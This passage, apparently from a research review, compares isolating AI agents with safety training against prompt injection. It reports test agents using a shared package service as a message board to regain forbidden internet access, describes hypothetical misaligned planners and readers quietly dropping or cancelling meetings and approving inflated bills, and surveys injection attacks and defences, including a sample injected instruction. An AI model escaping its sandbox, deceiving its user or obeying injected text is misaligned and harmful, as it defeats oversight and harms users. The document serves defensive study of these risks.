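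OpenAI staff missed several chances to stop the agents. An internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or did not see why it mattered.

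The monitoring had therefore partly worked, but the people who saw the warnings did not stop the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This should help if staff follow the rule, though frequent false alarms would put pressure on them to relax it.

### Failures to isolate and failures of isolation

Supporters of isolation can reply that in these cases developers failed to isolate their systems properly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that the OpenAI incident does not show containment to be inherently ineffective, because the package service violated known principles. According to the paper, developers need to apply those principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes.

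This is fair when the protection was known beforehand and the system lacked it. Anthropic's tests were supposed to run on a closed network, but the network was open. ChatGPT's apps share a context by design. Neither case is much evidence of how well a closed network or separate contexts would have worked.

The reply is only partly convincing in OpenAI's case. The company had separated the sandboxes, blocked their direct internet access and repaired the flaws it had found. Agents still reached the internet again through the rebuilt service less than two days after it came online. OpenAI could have avoided this by not sharing such a complicated service between sandboxes, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism recommends. But the agents needed software packages, and OpenAI had chosen to supply these through an internal service partly to keep the agents off the internet.

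The position paper also argues that explicit policies can improve steadily, because removing a permission never allows anything that the policy previously blocked. This is true only if the software enforces the policy correctly. OpenAI removed permissions after the crash, but the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service.

Removing shared services may not be enough either. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills. The claim that isolation works becomes untestable if its supporters answer every such escape by saying that the isolation was incomplete and a better virtual machine is needed.

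Developers can make the claim testable by stating in advance which components have to work, what they must prevent and how capable an agent they must withstand. If such an agent gets out, the design has failed, even if the cause was an unknown bug or a wrong setting. The proofs for isolated systems assume correct software and settings, so only experience can show how often real systems have them. OpenAI has now made a fairly specific claim of this sort, that even if agents take over an entire research cluster, they should find few or no ways out.

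The known incidents are too few and too selectively reported to give a failure rate. The Decoder describes a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes. To estimate how often isolation fails, researchers would also need to know how many attempts it stopped, and companies have less reason to publish those attempts.

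## Whether partitioning contains a misaligned model

A misaligned model is one whose aims conflict with what its developers and users intend. Alice's assistant could contain one even if its designers avoid the kinds of gaps that OpenAI's agents exploited, so that every message and action goes only where it should. Some researchers hope that a good enough partition would make even a misaligned model safe to use.

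### The argument for containment

In its strong form, this hope rests on four premises:

1. Complete mediation: every consequential act crosses a checked boundary.
2. Harmless outputs: the permitted outputs are harmless in every combination.
3. No outside coordination: the parts cannot coordinate outside the logged channels.
4. Trustworthy direction: whatever sets the tasks and policies is trustworthy.

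If all four are true, the whole system is safe even if its parts are not aligned.

If only permitted outputs can affect the world (complete mediation), and no combination of them does harm, the system is safe whatever its parts aim to do. But nobody can check every combination. An assistant that chooses among 20 permitted actions at each of ten steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences. A designer will therefore check the parts separately and hope that they don't work together. The person or program that decides what to permit and what counts as harm must also be trustworthy.

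### A misaligned quarantined model

Suppose the model that reads Alice's email learned during training to favor one software company. It has no tools and no access to the reset code, and it can answer only with a weekday or "none". When a salesperson from a rival company asks to meet on Thursday, the model answers "none", so Alice never hears about the request.

If a misaligned model gives a false answer in the right form over the logged channel, the monitor lets it through. The assumption that outputs are harmless then fails, just as it does when an attacker causes a false answer.

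Misbehavior is harder to trace when it comes from a misaligned model than when it comes from a prompt injection. An injection leaves hostile text that an investigator can find, but here the rival's email is ordinary. Starting a new thread doesn't remove the model's preference, because the preference is in the weights.

Partitioning still limits the damage well here. The model can lose Alice a meeting or put one on the wrong day, but it cannot send her reset code to anyone. Her designer could also compare a sample of the logged answers with the original emails, which might reveal that one company's requests keep disappearing.

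### A misaligned planner

The planner reads Alice's request and directs the other parts, so the design's assumption of trustworthy direction fails if the planner is misaligned. The labels and the monitor still block forbidden actions, such as emailing the reset code to a stranger, but the planner can pursue its aims through permitted ones. If Alice asks it to arrange a meeting with someone who sells a competing assistant, it could offer only Alice's least convenient hours and later cancel, citing a false conflict. Alice's policy allows the assistant to propose times and cancel meetings, and no simple rule separates good reasons for doing so from bad ones.

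The planner may also influence its own permissions, for example if one model both plans and writes the policy, as in Progent's tests. In Prudentia, the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, the planner decides when to ask the user to endorse untrusted data. It must first give a reason for opening the data and list the tool calls it intends to make. This helps an honest planner avoid unnecessary requests, but a dishonest one could give a false reason.

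If a person or a separate program wrote the policy instead, the harm would depend on how much the policy allowed. A planner that can only propose meeting times could cause little more than inconvenience, but one that can change a company's production systems could do serious damage using only permitted actions.

### The same weights in both roles

Many partitioned systems use the same model for planning and reading, because one model is cheaper to maintain and the designer has already chosen the best one available. If that model is misaligned, neither copy is a reliable safeguard against the other.

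Suppose Alice's assistant also pays her bills. The planner writes a plan that requires her approval for each payment unless the quarantined model marks the bill as urgent. The quarantined model then marks an inflated bill from a company it favours as urgent. A well-behaved model in either role would have prevented this, either by leaving the exception out of the plan or by not triggering it. Because both models have the same aim, the assistant pays the bill without Alice's approval, and the log shows a plausible plan and a permitted answer.

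The premise of no outside coordination was meant to rule out parts combining like this. Models might violate it by coordinating covertly through ordinary-looking messages or by predicting each other's choices. But the copies in this example don't need to coordinate, because training gave them the same aim. The premise would have to be strengthened to say that the parts are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction.

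### Which models researchers trust

Most of the formal and experimental work on partitioned agents does not cover misaligned planners. Kolluri and colleagues state that their threat model, like those of earlier information-flow defences, assumes that the user, the planner's model and the tools are trusted and that only the data sources may be hostile. Dongol's security definition likewise permits a leak that the planner itself wrote into the plan.

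Results from these systems do apply in part to a misaligned quarantined model. If a design gives that model no way to add a tool call, an attempt to add one fails whether hostile text or bad training caused it. Garby and colleagues' theorem is broader because it holds whatever any model replies. But it covers only flows of labelled data, so the planner could still cancel Alice's meetings.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats every model as untrusted, without assuming or ruling out that it is misaligned, cheats on its training objective, or has a backdoor hidden in its weights. It doesn't count a prohibited action as a security violation if the monitor blocks it first. By this standard, a system could be secure even if its model repeatedly tried to email a reset code, as long as the monitor blocked every attempt.

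The paper supports complete mediation, but it doesn't claim that such a system would be safe in every sense or that everything a policy permits is harmless. It sets aside how to eliminate deceptive behaviour within models and broader questions of existential risk.

### Services and roles

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. He proposed comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks. Together they could do anything a general AI could, including developing new services.

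Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow job. A good machine translator, for example, needs knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Developers can also limit what a component learns, restart it between tasks and test it separately. Some components can propose solutions while others check them for faults. In a suitable design, he argues, adding more untrustworthy components can make the system safer.

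This comes close to the strong claim, but Drexler qualifies it. The components must be diverse, because checks do little good unless they are independent. He also writes that his approach would mitigate but not solve the problem of controlling general agents, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected specialised systems to provide AI services. In an update four years later, he observed that one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He now favoured role architectures, in which general models fill narrow roles. One instance might propose plans, another evaluate them and a third carry out the chosen plan, while people make the important choices. The system acts in small steps to limit the damage from a mistake in any one role.

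A role architecture requires less of the model than a fully autonomous agent would, because the model has to behave well only in particular roles and can sometimes fail. But the design still relies on the model doing roughly what people want most of the time. It protects much less against a model that behaves well until it gets a valuable opportunity to misbehave.

### Proof instead of trust

The Open Agency Architecture relies on mathematical proof to control an untrusted AI. It later developed into Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA. The basic plan has four stages:

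1. People and AI systems build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, which people can understand.
2. People specify which outcomes the system must avoid or achieve.
3. A powerful AI searches for a way of acting that meets the specification.
4. Software checks the proof that it does so in every case the world model allows.

The AI in the third stage doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a correct checker will reject any false proof. If the AI searches badly, it may find nothing. Checking its proofs is a more ambitious version of checking a CaMeL plan before it runs.

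In terms of the four premises, the proof would establish that the permitted actions are harmless, but only according to the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out a chemical reaction, the proof cannot rule out harm from that reaction. The plan therefore depends on the hypotheses that people can build and understand a sufficiently accurate world model, and that a manageable set of formal conditions would rule out catastrophe.

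Critics argue that the plan doesn't avoid the alignment problem, because an AI able to find such a solution would already pose it. Supporters reply that the AI's output takes effect only after the check, and that the plan is a temporary measure to prevent disaster while people work on the harder question of values. This reply is reasonable if the hypotheses hold, but they are very demanding. A designer can list the tools and label the data for Alice's assistant, but a comparable model of factories, diseases and financial markets would be far harder to build.

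### Review by a fresh instance

*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposes a simpler method. Before an agent acts, software gives the agent's plan to a new instance of a language model and asks how the plan could fail or what its worst side effect might be. Other instances estimate how likely each problem is. The software averages these estimates and, if the danger is too great, has the agent revise the plan or asks a person.

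The reviewers have not seen the discussion that led to the plan, so earlier reasoning can influence them only through the plan's description. A misaligned instance would have to get a harmful plan past all the other instances. The review could also be easy to adopt, since developers already have a reason to check whether plans will work.

The proposal acknowledges that the reviewers may share the planner's blind spots, or may all interpret the goal in a way its author never intended. Developers will also be tempted to weaken a review that costs too much or rejects too many plans. For these reasons, the proposal describes internal review as too unreliable for a fully autonomous agent and recommends combining it with other safeguards.

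### Structural alignment

Structural alignment is a recent proposal to build constraints into an AI's architecture instead of correcting its behaviour after training. All computation would pass through a hierarchy of layers. If a parent asked how to treat a child's fever, a fixed top layer would flag the child's safety, a policy layer would add a warning about aspirin, and a medical layer would answer within those limits.

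The same constraints would apply during training. Let θ be the model's weights, L(θ) its ordinary training error and C(θ) a measure of how far it violates the fixed constraints. Training would then

minimise L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0

The top layer would probably need a learned model, because it has to judge matters such as whether an answer could harm a child. That model could make mistakes or be misaligned itself, and a constraint that holds on the training examples may fail on a new question. Supporters compare the layer to the kernel of an operating system, which controls what programs can access, but a kernel checks exact conditions, such as whether a program may read a particular part of memory.

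The proposal has not yet been built, and it leaves open who should choose the constraints. If designers could build layers that nothing bypassed, it would strengthen complete mediation, but the outputs could still be harmful if the constraints measured harm poorly.

### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Checking each part separately cannot show that the whole is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with a deliberately small example. Suppose capability c is forbidden and requires both a and b:

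a and b → c

An agent with only a cannot reach c, and neither can an agent with only b, but they can if they combine their capabilities. In Alice's case, a might be access to the reset code and b the ability to email strangers. A diagram with arrows between pairs of capabilities would miss the problem, because neither a nor b alone leads to c.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that no certificate for individual agents, however strict, can pick out exactly the safe combinations. The proof uses, roughly, two writers and two readers. Each writer leaves half of a harmful program, and only the reader with the same number can complete it. Writer 1 is safe with reader 2, and writer 2 is safe with reader 1, so all four agents must receive the certificate. But writer 1 and reader 1 are then both certified, even though they can complete the program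 together.

A cautious designer could refuse to certify writer 1. This would prevent the harmful pair, but it would also rule out a safe pair. The proof therefore allows for safe systems that exclude some useful combinations.

These failures also occur in tests of actual agent software. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examined updates to the components of a harness, the software that surrounds a model. For each set of three updates, the researchers tested all eight combinations. They counted a three-way failure only if the combination of all three updates broke a safety rule while the other seven were safe and still useful. They found such failures on both AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. A developer who tested every update alone and in pairs would have missed them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 updates have more than a million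 combinations.

The best reply is that a designer can check the whole system as it runs. A label on the reset code follows it through every part, so the monitor can block the leak without a list of dangerous combinations. This works for secrets because the rule about who may read them is the same everywhere. Harms such as an unfair decision or a dangerous design are harder to catch this way because they may not depend on any labelled data.

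The monitor also has to see all the parts. *Pandora's Toolbox* points out that agents may belong to different parties with different safety mechanisms. For example, if Alice's assistant is exchanging messages with a stranger's assistant, Alice's monitor can inspect her assistant's messages but cannot read the other assistant's context.

### Goals that no part has

A combination can also behave as if it had a goal that none of its parts has. Suppose one service schedules Alice's meetings, another counts how many take place, and a third adjusts the scheduler's instructions to raise the count. Her calendar might fill with pointless meetings even though each service is doing its job. If fewer people cancelled when invitations sounded urgent, the system would also exaggerate the urgency of meetings.

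Drexler warned in 2019 that connected services could develop unintended and possibly risky agent-like behaviour. He called for research on designing stable systems and on the kinds of agents that might emerge from them.

Designers can often interrupt such a loop, for example by stopping the third service from changing instructions automatically or by having Alice judge whether the meetings were useful. Partitioning helps by making the connections between services explicit, so designers can inspect them. But the loop can arise even if every part is aligned, and a monitor that checks one invitation at a time would probably miss it.

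### Errors that copies share

A second opinion is valuable only if the second model can catch what the first one missed. Suppose several reviewers examine a bad plan. Let s be the share of bad plans that fall into a blind spot common to all of them, and let q be the chance that one reviewer misses any other bad plan. If their remaining mistakes are independent, n reviewers all miss a bad plan with probability

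s + (1 − s)qⁿ

If all reviewers share a blind spot that hides 5 percent of bad plans (s), and each independently misses 10 percent of the rest (q), one reviewer misses 14.5 percent of bad plans, two miss about 6 percent and three miss 5.1 percent. More reviewers cannot bring the figure below 5 percent. If the planner has the same blind spot, it may also produce the plans they all miss more often than chance.

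*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed in 97 percent of the cases where both were wrong. In Hugging Face data on 349 models, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on errors, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points. In a second data set of 71 models, the figure for sharing a company was 2.2 points.

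Using models from different companies therefore helps, but perhaps less than a designer would hope. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so pairing the best model from one company with the best from another may still leave many shared errors. The models in the study are now old, and wrong answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about bad aims, because two models could make the same factual mistakes and still have different goals.

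*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* explains why diversity among models matters more now than it seemed to in 2019. It criticises Drexler's report for neglecting foundation models, which companies train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A company can now use one foundation model for every role. Readers of the report could easily have imagined a separate model trained from scratch for each role, which would have provided much of the diversity automatically.

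Drexler replies in an update that developers can still diversify models through training, fine-tuning and prompting. These methods are unlikely to be equally effective. Prompting a model to act as a harsh critic changes its task but not its weights, while training on different data might remove some faults that the models share. A designer could test this by giving the planner and the reviewer the same plans with known faults, then counting how many faults both miss. The test would reveal only the kinds of faults that the designer thought to include.

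### Policies that miss what people want

A policy written in advance will permit some actions that people don't want. A well-behaved planner usually avoids these actions because it is trying to do what the user meant, but a misaligned planner has a reason to look for them, and a more capable one will find more. A policy can therefore work well for years and then fail when a developer installs a new model.

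Defenders of structural approaches can reply that a policy need not capture everything people value. Laws don't either, but they prohibit many of the worst actions. Drexler similarly notes in the update to *Reframing Superintelligence* that most AI nightmares involve felonies. A policy against unauthorised access, fraud and physical harm would cover many of these scenarios, provided the monitor could recognise violations in a sequence of tool calls.

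Drexler also suggests training models to predict which actions people would approve of. These models could cover cases that no written rule mentions. He cautions that such a model may judge a plan's expected results well and still miss consequences that nobody predicted. If a misaligned planner also describes the expected results, the approval model would be judging a description written to win its approval. A separate model could predict the results instead, but it would have to be independent of the planner for the reasons given above.

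### Pressure towards general agents

A sound partition only helps if companies use it. Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents offered no compelling value over a system of services, and that competition gave companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Yet he expected people to build such agents unless someone prevented it, because so many wanted to. In a later update, he wrote that language models might make general agents easier to build than he had thought, and that their development "seems likely", partly because of inertia and bragging rights.

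Someone who wants an AI to make money with little supervision may also prefer an agent that can choose its own methods, since each restriction might rule out a profitable method. Drexler mentions money-maximising agents as a particularly difficult case.

His partial reply is that demand for general models doesn't have to become demand for unrestricted agents, because developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role. In the update, he writes that this kind of specialisation improves performance, lowers costs and makes behaviour more reliable. A company can therefore use the most capable model available and still limit the model's data, tools and outputs. But Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes when it was protected, and a company with a similar loss would lose sales to rivals that accept the risk of running agents without these limits.

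## Isolation compared with safety training

A company that finds isolation too costly can instead try to train the model to resist attacks. Safety training changes a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests, ignores injected instructions or pursues the goals its developers intended. If this training worked perfectly against injection, Alice's assistant could read a stranger's email while it had the reset code in its context and access to the send tool, and it would still send only her free hours.

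### Ranking instructions by source

One method teaches a model to weigh instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares existing models to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. It ranks the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then tool results. The stranger's email reaches Alice's assistant as a tool result, so its instructions rank lowest.

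They created training examples for both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in some sentences. Those sentences contain a claim that the model is now a greeting bot and an instruction to output "Howdy, partner!" The correct answer is still the list of verbs, "are, output".

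With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63 percent. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30 percent, although the new training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but OpenAI still uses the hierarchy and has added a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give an exact version of the rule. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then

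Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets share at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

If the system message asks for fewer than 100 words and the user asks for Spanish, the model should give a short answer in Spanish. If the model then reads a web page with an instruction to answer in English, no response can follow all three instructions, so the model should ignore the one on the page.

This rule, read literally, does not protect Alice's code. The assistant could satisfy both her request and the attacker's by sending her free hours and the code in one reply, unless a higher-ranked instruction forbade sending the code. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. An email assistant can't always do that, because Alice may want it to act on a request in an email. It then has to judge what she would want, because the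 ranking alone doesn't determine that.

### Separate formats for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised queries that protect databases. The developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. Ordinary software joins them with special separator tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker can't forge a separator. The researchers then trained the model to ignore extra instructions in the data, using examples that contained them.

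The model still has to learn what the separator means, because nothing inside it enforces the boundary. StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack in its tests to below 2 percent. On Llama, it reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, only from 97 to 58 percent.

*SecAlign* (2024) used preference training instead. Given two responses to the same input, the model learns to make the one that follows the trusted instruction more likely relative to the one that follows the attacker's. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign resisted almost all the injections that GCG generated. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that StruQ and SecAlign both reduced utility somewhat, contrary to the original claims.

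These approaches have since largely merged. Chen and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as generalising StruQ to more kinds of message, and newer work on the hierarchy uses preference training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and treats violations near the top as more serious. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its training pairs from two text-processing instructions. A Python program carries out each instruction, so creating the answers does not require a language model.

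### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Most of these defences looked strong when researchers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against adaptive attackers, who know how a defence works and change their attacks to beat it.

All their attacks repeat a cycle of proposing a text, scoring its effect and using the score to write a better one. One version follows the model's gradients. Another trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they succeed. A third keeps the best attacks so far and has a language model vary them. The researchers also ran an online contest with over 500 human participants.

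| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training with separate formats | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Preference training for agents | 96% |
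| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data disrupts a secret test task | every case |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a different task and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Meta SecAlign had reported that 2 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, while most of the others protect against prompt injection.

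One attack on Prompt Sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request, presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to finish before fulfilling that request. The repetition did not help because the attack seemed to serve the request. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

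Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation to find out whether a defence could be broken, however much effort that took. An ordinary criminal might give up sooner. None of the twelve defences they tested separates the model that reads from the model that acts, so the study is not evidence against isolation.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Researchers had already found that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect them against new ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that continually searches for new attacks has made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only to the kinds of attack it searches for. Developers have since applied the same idea to language models.

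In IH-Challenge, each task starts with a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained and revises it within a fixed budget. The model being trained then trains on the final message, and a short Python program checks whether its response obeyed the rule. Some tasks involve allowed requests that look forbidden. In one, the prompt contains a password and states that it isn't confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure.

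Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its share of correct responses against human attackers who adapted rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. Its scores on science and mathematics questions barely changed, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 percent. It became no better at resolving conflicts between system and developer instructions.

OpenAI has applied similar methods to its products. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in OpenAI's browser agent. *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) introduced a stronger attacker, which trains alongside a group of defending models. GPT‑Red is rewarded when an attack works. The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything.

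GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

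### What the current rates mean

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-Red adapts, since it sees how a model responds and tries again. The figure is an average over all its attempts, so it is not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If p is the chance that one attempt works and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

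1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 0.05 percent per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would give the attacker a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Alice might notice 1,000 strange emails, but an attacker could instead send one email to each of a million people and expect about 500 successes. Real attempts are not independent, and most attackers have nothing as good as GPT-Red. On the other hand, although the test scenarios were new to GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's methods, so a different attacker might do better.

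The rate also varies with the kind of attack. An early version of GPT-Red produced an attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning in the text the model reads. The attack succeeded over 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports a rate below 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could still be many times higher than the overall average.

Independent results are harder to find. The outside company that attacked Claude's auto mode failed in all 720 attempts. If the true success rate were 0.4 percent, 720 independent attempts would still all fail about 6 percent of the time. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL, but those attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-Red could consistently break the same model. Zhou and colleagues' *From Models to Services* reviews 120 studies, in which researchers tested defences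 on commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks.

### A benchmark that every model passes

AgentDojo has the same problem with newer models. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed writing agents' programs in Haskell, built ELBA and compared it with CaMeL. Unlike CaMeL's planner, an ELBA agent can read data and then write another program in response. The agent keeps its tools after reading untrusted text, and the policy allows or blocks its tool calls based on labels.

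The comparison paired each of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with each of 5 attacker goals, for 105 pairs. ELBA and CaMeL resisted every attack with all four models and all three attack styles, even with their policies switched off. Without policies, CaMeL still keeps untrusted text away from its planner, but ELBA lets the agent that reads the text call tools. ELBA's perfect score without policies therefore came from the models, which ignored these well-known injections.

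A benchmark like this can no longer show which design is safer, but it can still measure what each one costs. These are the numbers of Slack tasks completed out of 21 with no attack present:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBA without policies | 18 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| CaMeL without policies | 15 | 16 | 17 | 13 |
| ELBA with policies | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| CaMeL with policies | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

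With the policies on, ELBA completed 6 to 8 fewer tasks than without them, and CaMeL completed 9 to 12 fewer. ELBA still completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, though it took about three times as long to run. Without policies, the differences between the two systems are too small to mean much on 21 tasks.

To test the policies separately from the models' own resistance to attacks, the researchers also changed what the ELBA agents saw. Whenever an agent received data with an injection, they replaced its whole prompt with that data. The attacker's text became the agent's only instruction, and the models stopped resisting. The researchers ran the 105 pairs seven times for each model. Without policies, between 114 and 310 of the 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model, while none succeeded with policies. The researchers did not run this test on CaMeL.

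### The two approaches side by side

| | Isolation | Safety training |
|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | The monitor blocks whatever the policy forbids, if both are correct | Nothing; tests give a failure rate for the attacks tried |
| Against whom | Outsiders, and the model itself | Mainly attackers similar to those in training |
| Cost in utility | Often large, especially when tasks depend on untrusted text | Small in recent tests |
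| Cost in computation | Extra model calls on every task | A large cost during training, little afterwards |
| When it fails | The attacker can exploit the gap until somebody closes it | The model can misuse every permission it has |
| Checks from outside | Possible with access to the policy and software | Only by trying attacks |

Safety training is harder for outsiders to check than isolation because nobody can read a rule against injection in the model's weights. *From Models to Services* explains that a company that buys a model through a reseller cannot normally verify which model answers its requests. Test results for one version may not apply to the next. An explicit policy stays the same when the model changes, and software can check it against a specification. But a customer who sees only a finished product can't inspect its monitor unless the developer allows it.

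GPT-Red's training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of its kind. OpenAI can spread this cost over all its users, but a developer who isolates an agent pays for the extra calls on each task and also has to write a policy.

### What each can do alone

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to email an elderly neighbour, posing as his bank, and ask for his card number. She is the authorised user, the email goes to the recipient she chose, and no untrusted text is involved. Her policy allows her to email anyone, so the message breaks no rule that the monitor enforces. A well-trained model could recognise the fraud and refuse to write it.

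Training can improve this kind of judgement. Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message and found that their training cut GPT-5-Mini's unsafe responses from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, while the model became more helpful on the same tests. A monitor would need to interpret the content of the email to apply a rule against fraud.

Training also helps where an isolated design still depends on a model's answer. The monitor cannot detect when a hostile email has made the quarantined model report the wrong weekday, but a trained model may ignore the email's instructions. Wallace and colleagues' verb example closely resembles this model's task. A quarantined model never needs to follow instructions in the text it reads, so its developers can train it more strictly than a general assistant.

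Isolation can prevent harm without anyone having to predict what the model will do. If the reset code is not in the model's context and the send tool can't reach it, the model cannot send the code, however badly its training failed. Isolation can also prevent ordinary mistakes. Zhou and colleagues asked two agents using the same model to compile bibliographies on 100 topics. The unrestricted agent gave wrong details in 19 of 1,002 citations. The ELBA agent, whose entries had to come from DBLP, gave wrong details in none of its 925 citations.

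Low injection rates after this training, like AgentDojo's scores, are not evidence that a model has good aims. GPT-Red's defenders earn rewards for finishing the user's task and resisting an outsider, and a model with hidden aims could do both.

### Whether strict isolation is worth its cost

The case against strict isolation is that its drawbacks increasingly outweigh its benefits as models improve. If a model follows one injection in 2,000, even from a strong attacker, few users would give up a large share of their completed tasks to remove the remaining risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside the model take engineering work and make agents slower and less useful.

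A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let a be the share of tasks that contain an attack, p the chance that the model follows it and H the harm if it does. Let u be the share of tasks that isolation prevents the agent from completing, and V the value of a task. If isolation stops every attack, it is worth having when

a × p × H > u × V

Suppose 1 percent of tasks contain an attack, p is 0.05 percent, and each task is worth a dollar. Suppose also that isolation loses a third of tasks, roughly the share of successes the protected bug-fixing agent lost. Isolation is then worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about $67,000 of damage. Few meeting requests put that much at risk, but giving an agent access to a company's payments could.

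The least reliable part of this calculation is p. If somebody discovers an attack that works 95 percent of the time, as imitated reasoning did on GPT-5.1, the threshold is about $35. Developers can't know in advance when somebody will find such an attack. Attackers also choose their targets, so agents with access to more money will face more attacks and better ones. A success rate measured on one set of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the attacks that matter most.

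*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a model's own separation of instructions from data. It notes that the same model can behave differently on repeated runs, and that even without randomness, small changes to an input can produce a forbidden action. The history of broken defences supports the conjecture but does not prove it. Nasr and colleagues' attacks came before GPT-5.6, and nobody has published a comparable study of that model.

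The evidence for guarantees has a similar gap, because nobody has measured how often the software that provides them is faulty. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 bug in Claude Code, which made it check only the first part of a combined command against the list of forbidden ones. OpenAI's July 2026 incident involved a much larger failure of the same general kind.

Isolation may also reduce performance less as models improve. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' maintenance tests, it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate by less than one point but Fable 5's by more than 13. If isolation consistently hinders better planners less, both p and u will shrink as models improve, so greater robustness won't necessarily make isolation less worthwhile. For now, the case for strict isolation is strongest in work where one mistake would be expensive or impossible to undo. For low-stakes work, a well-trained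 model with a few sensible limits may be enough.

### How independently the layers fail

Using both approaches helps most if they fail for different reasons. The chance that an attack gets past a trained model and a monitor is

P(the model follows it) × P(the monitor allows it, given that the model followed it)

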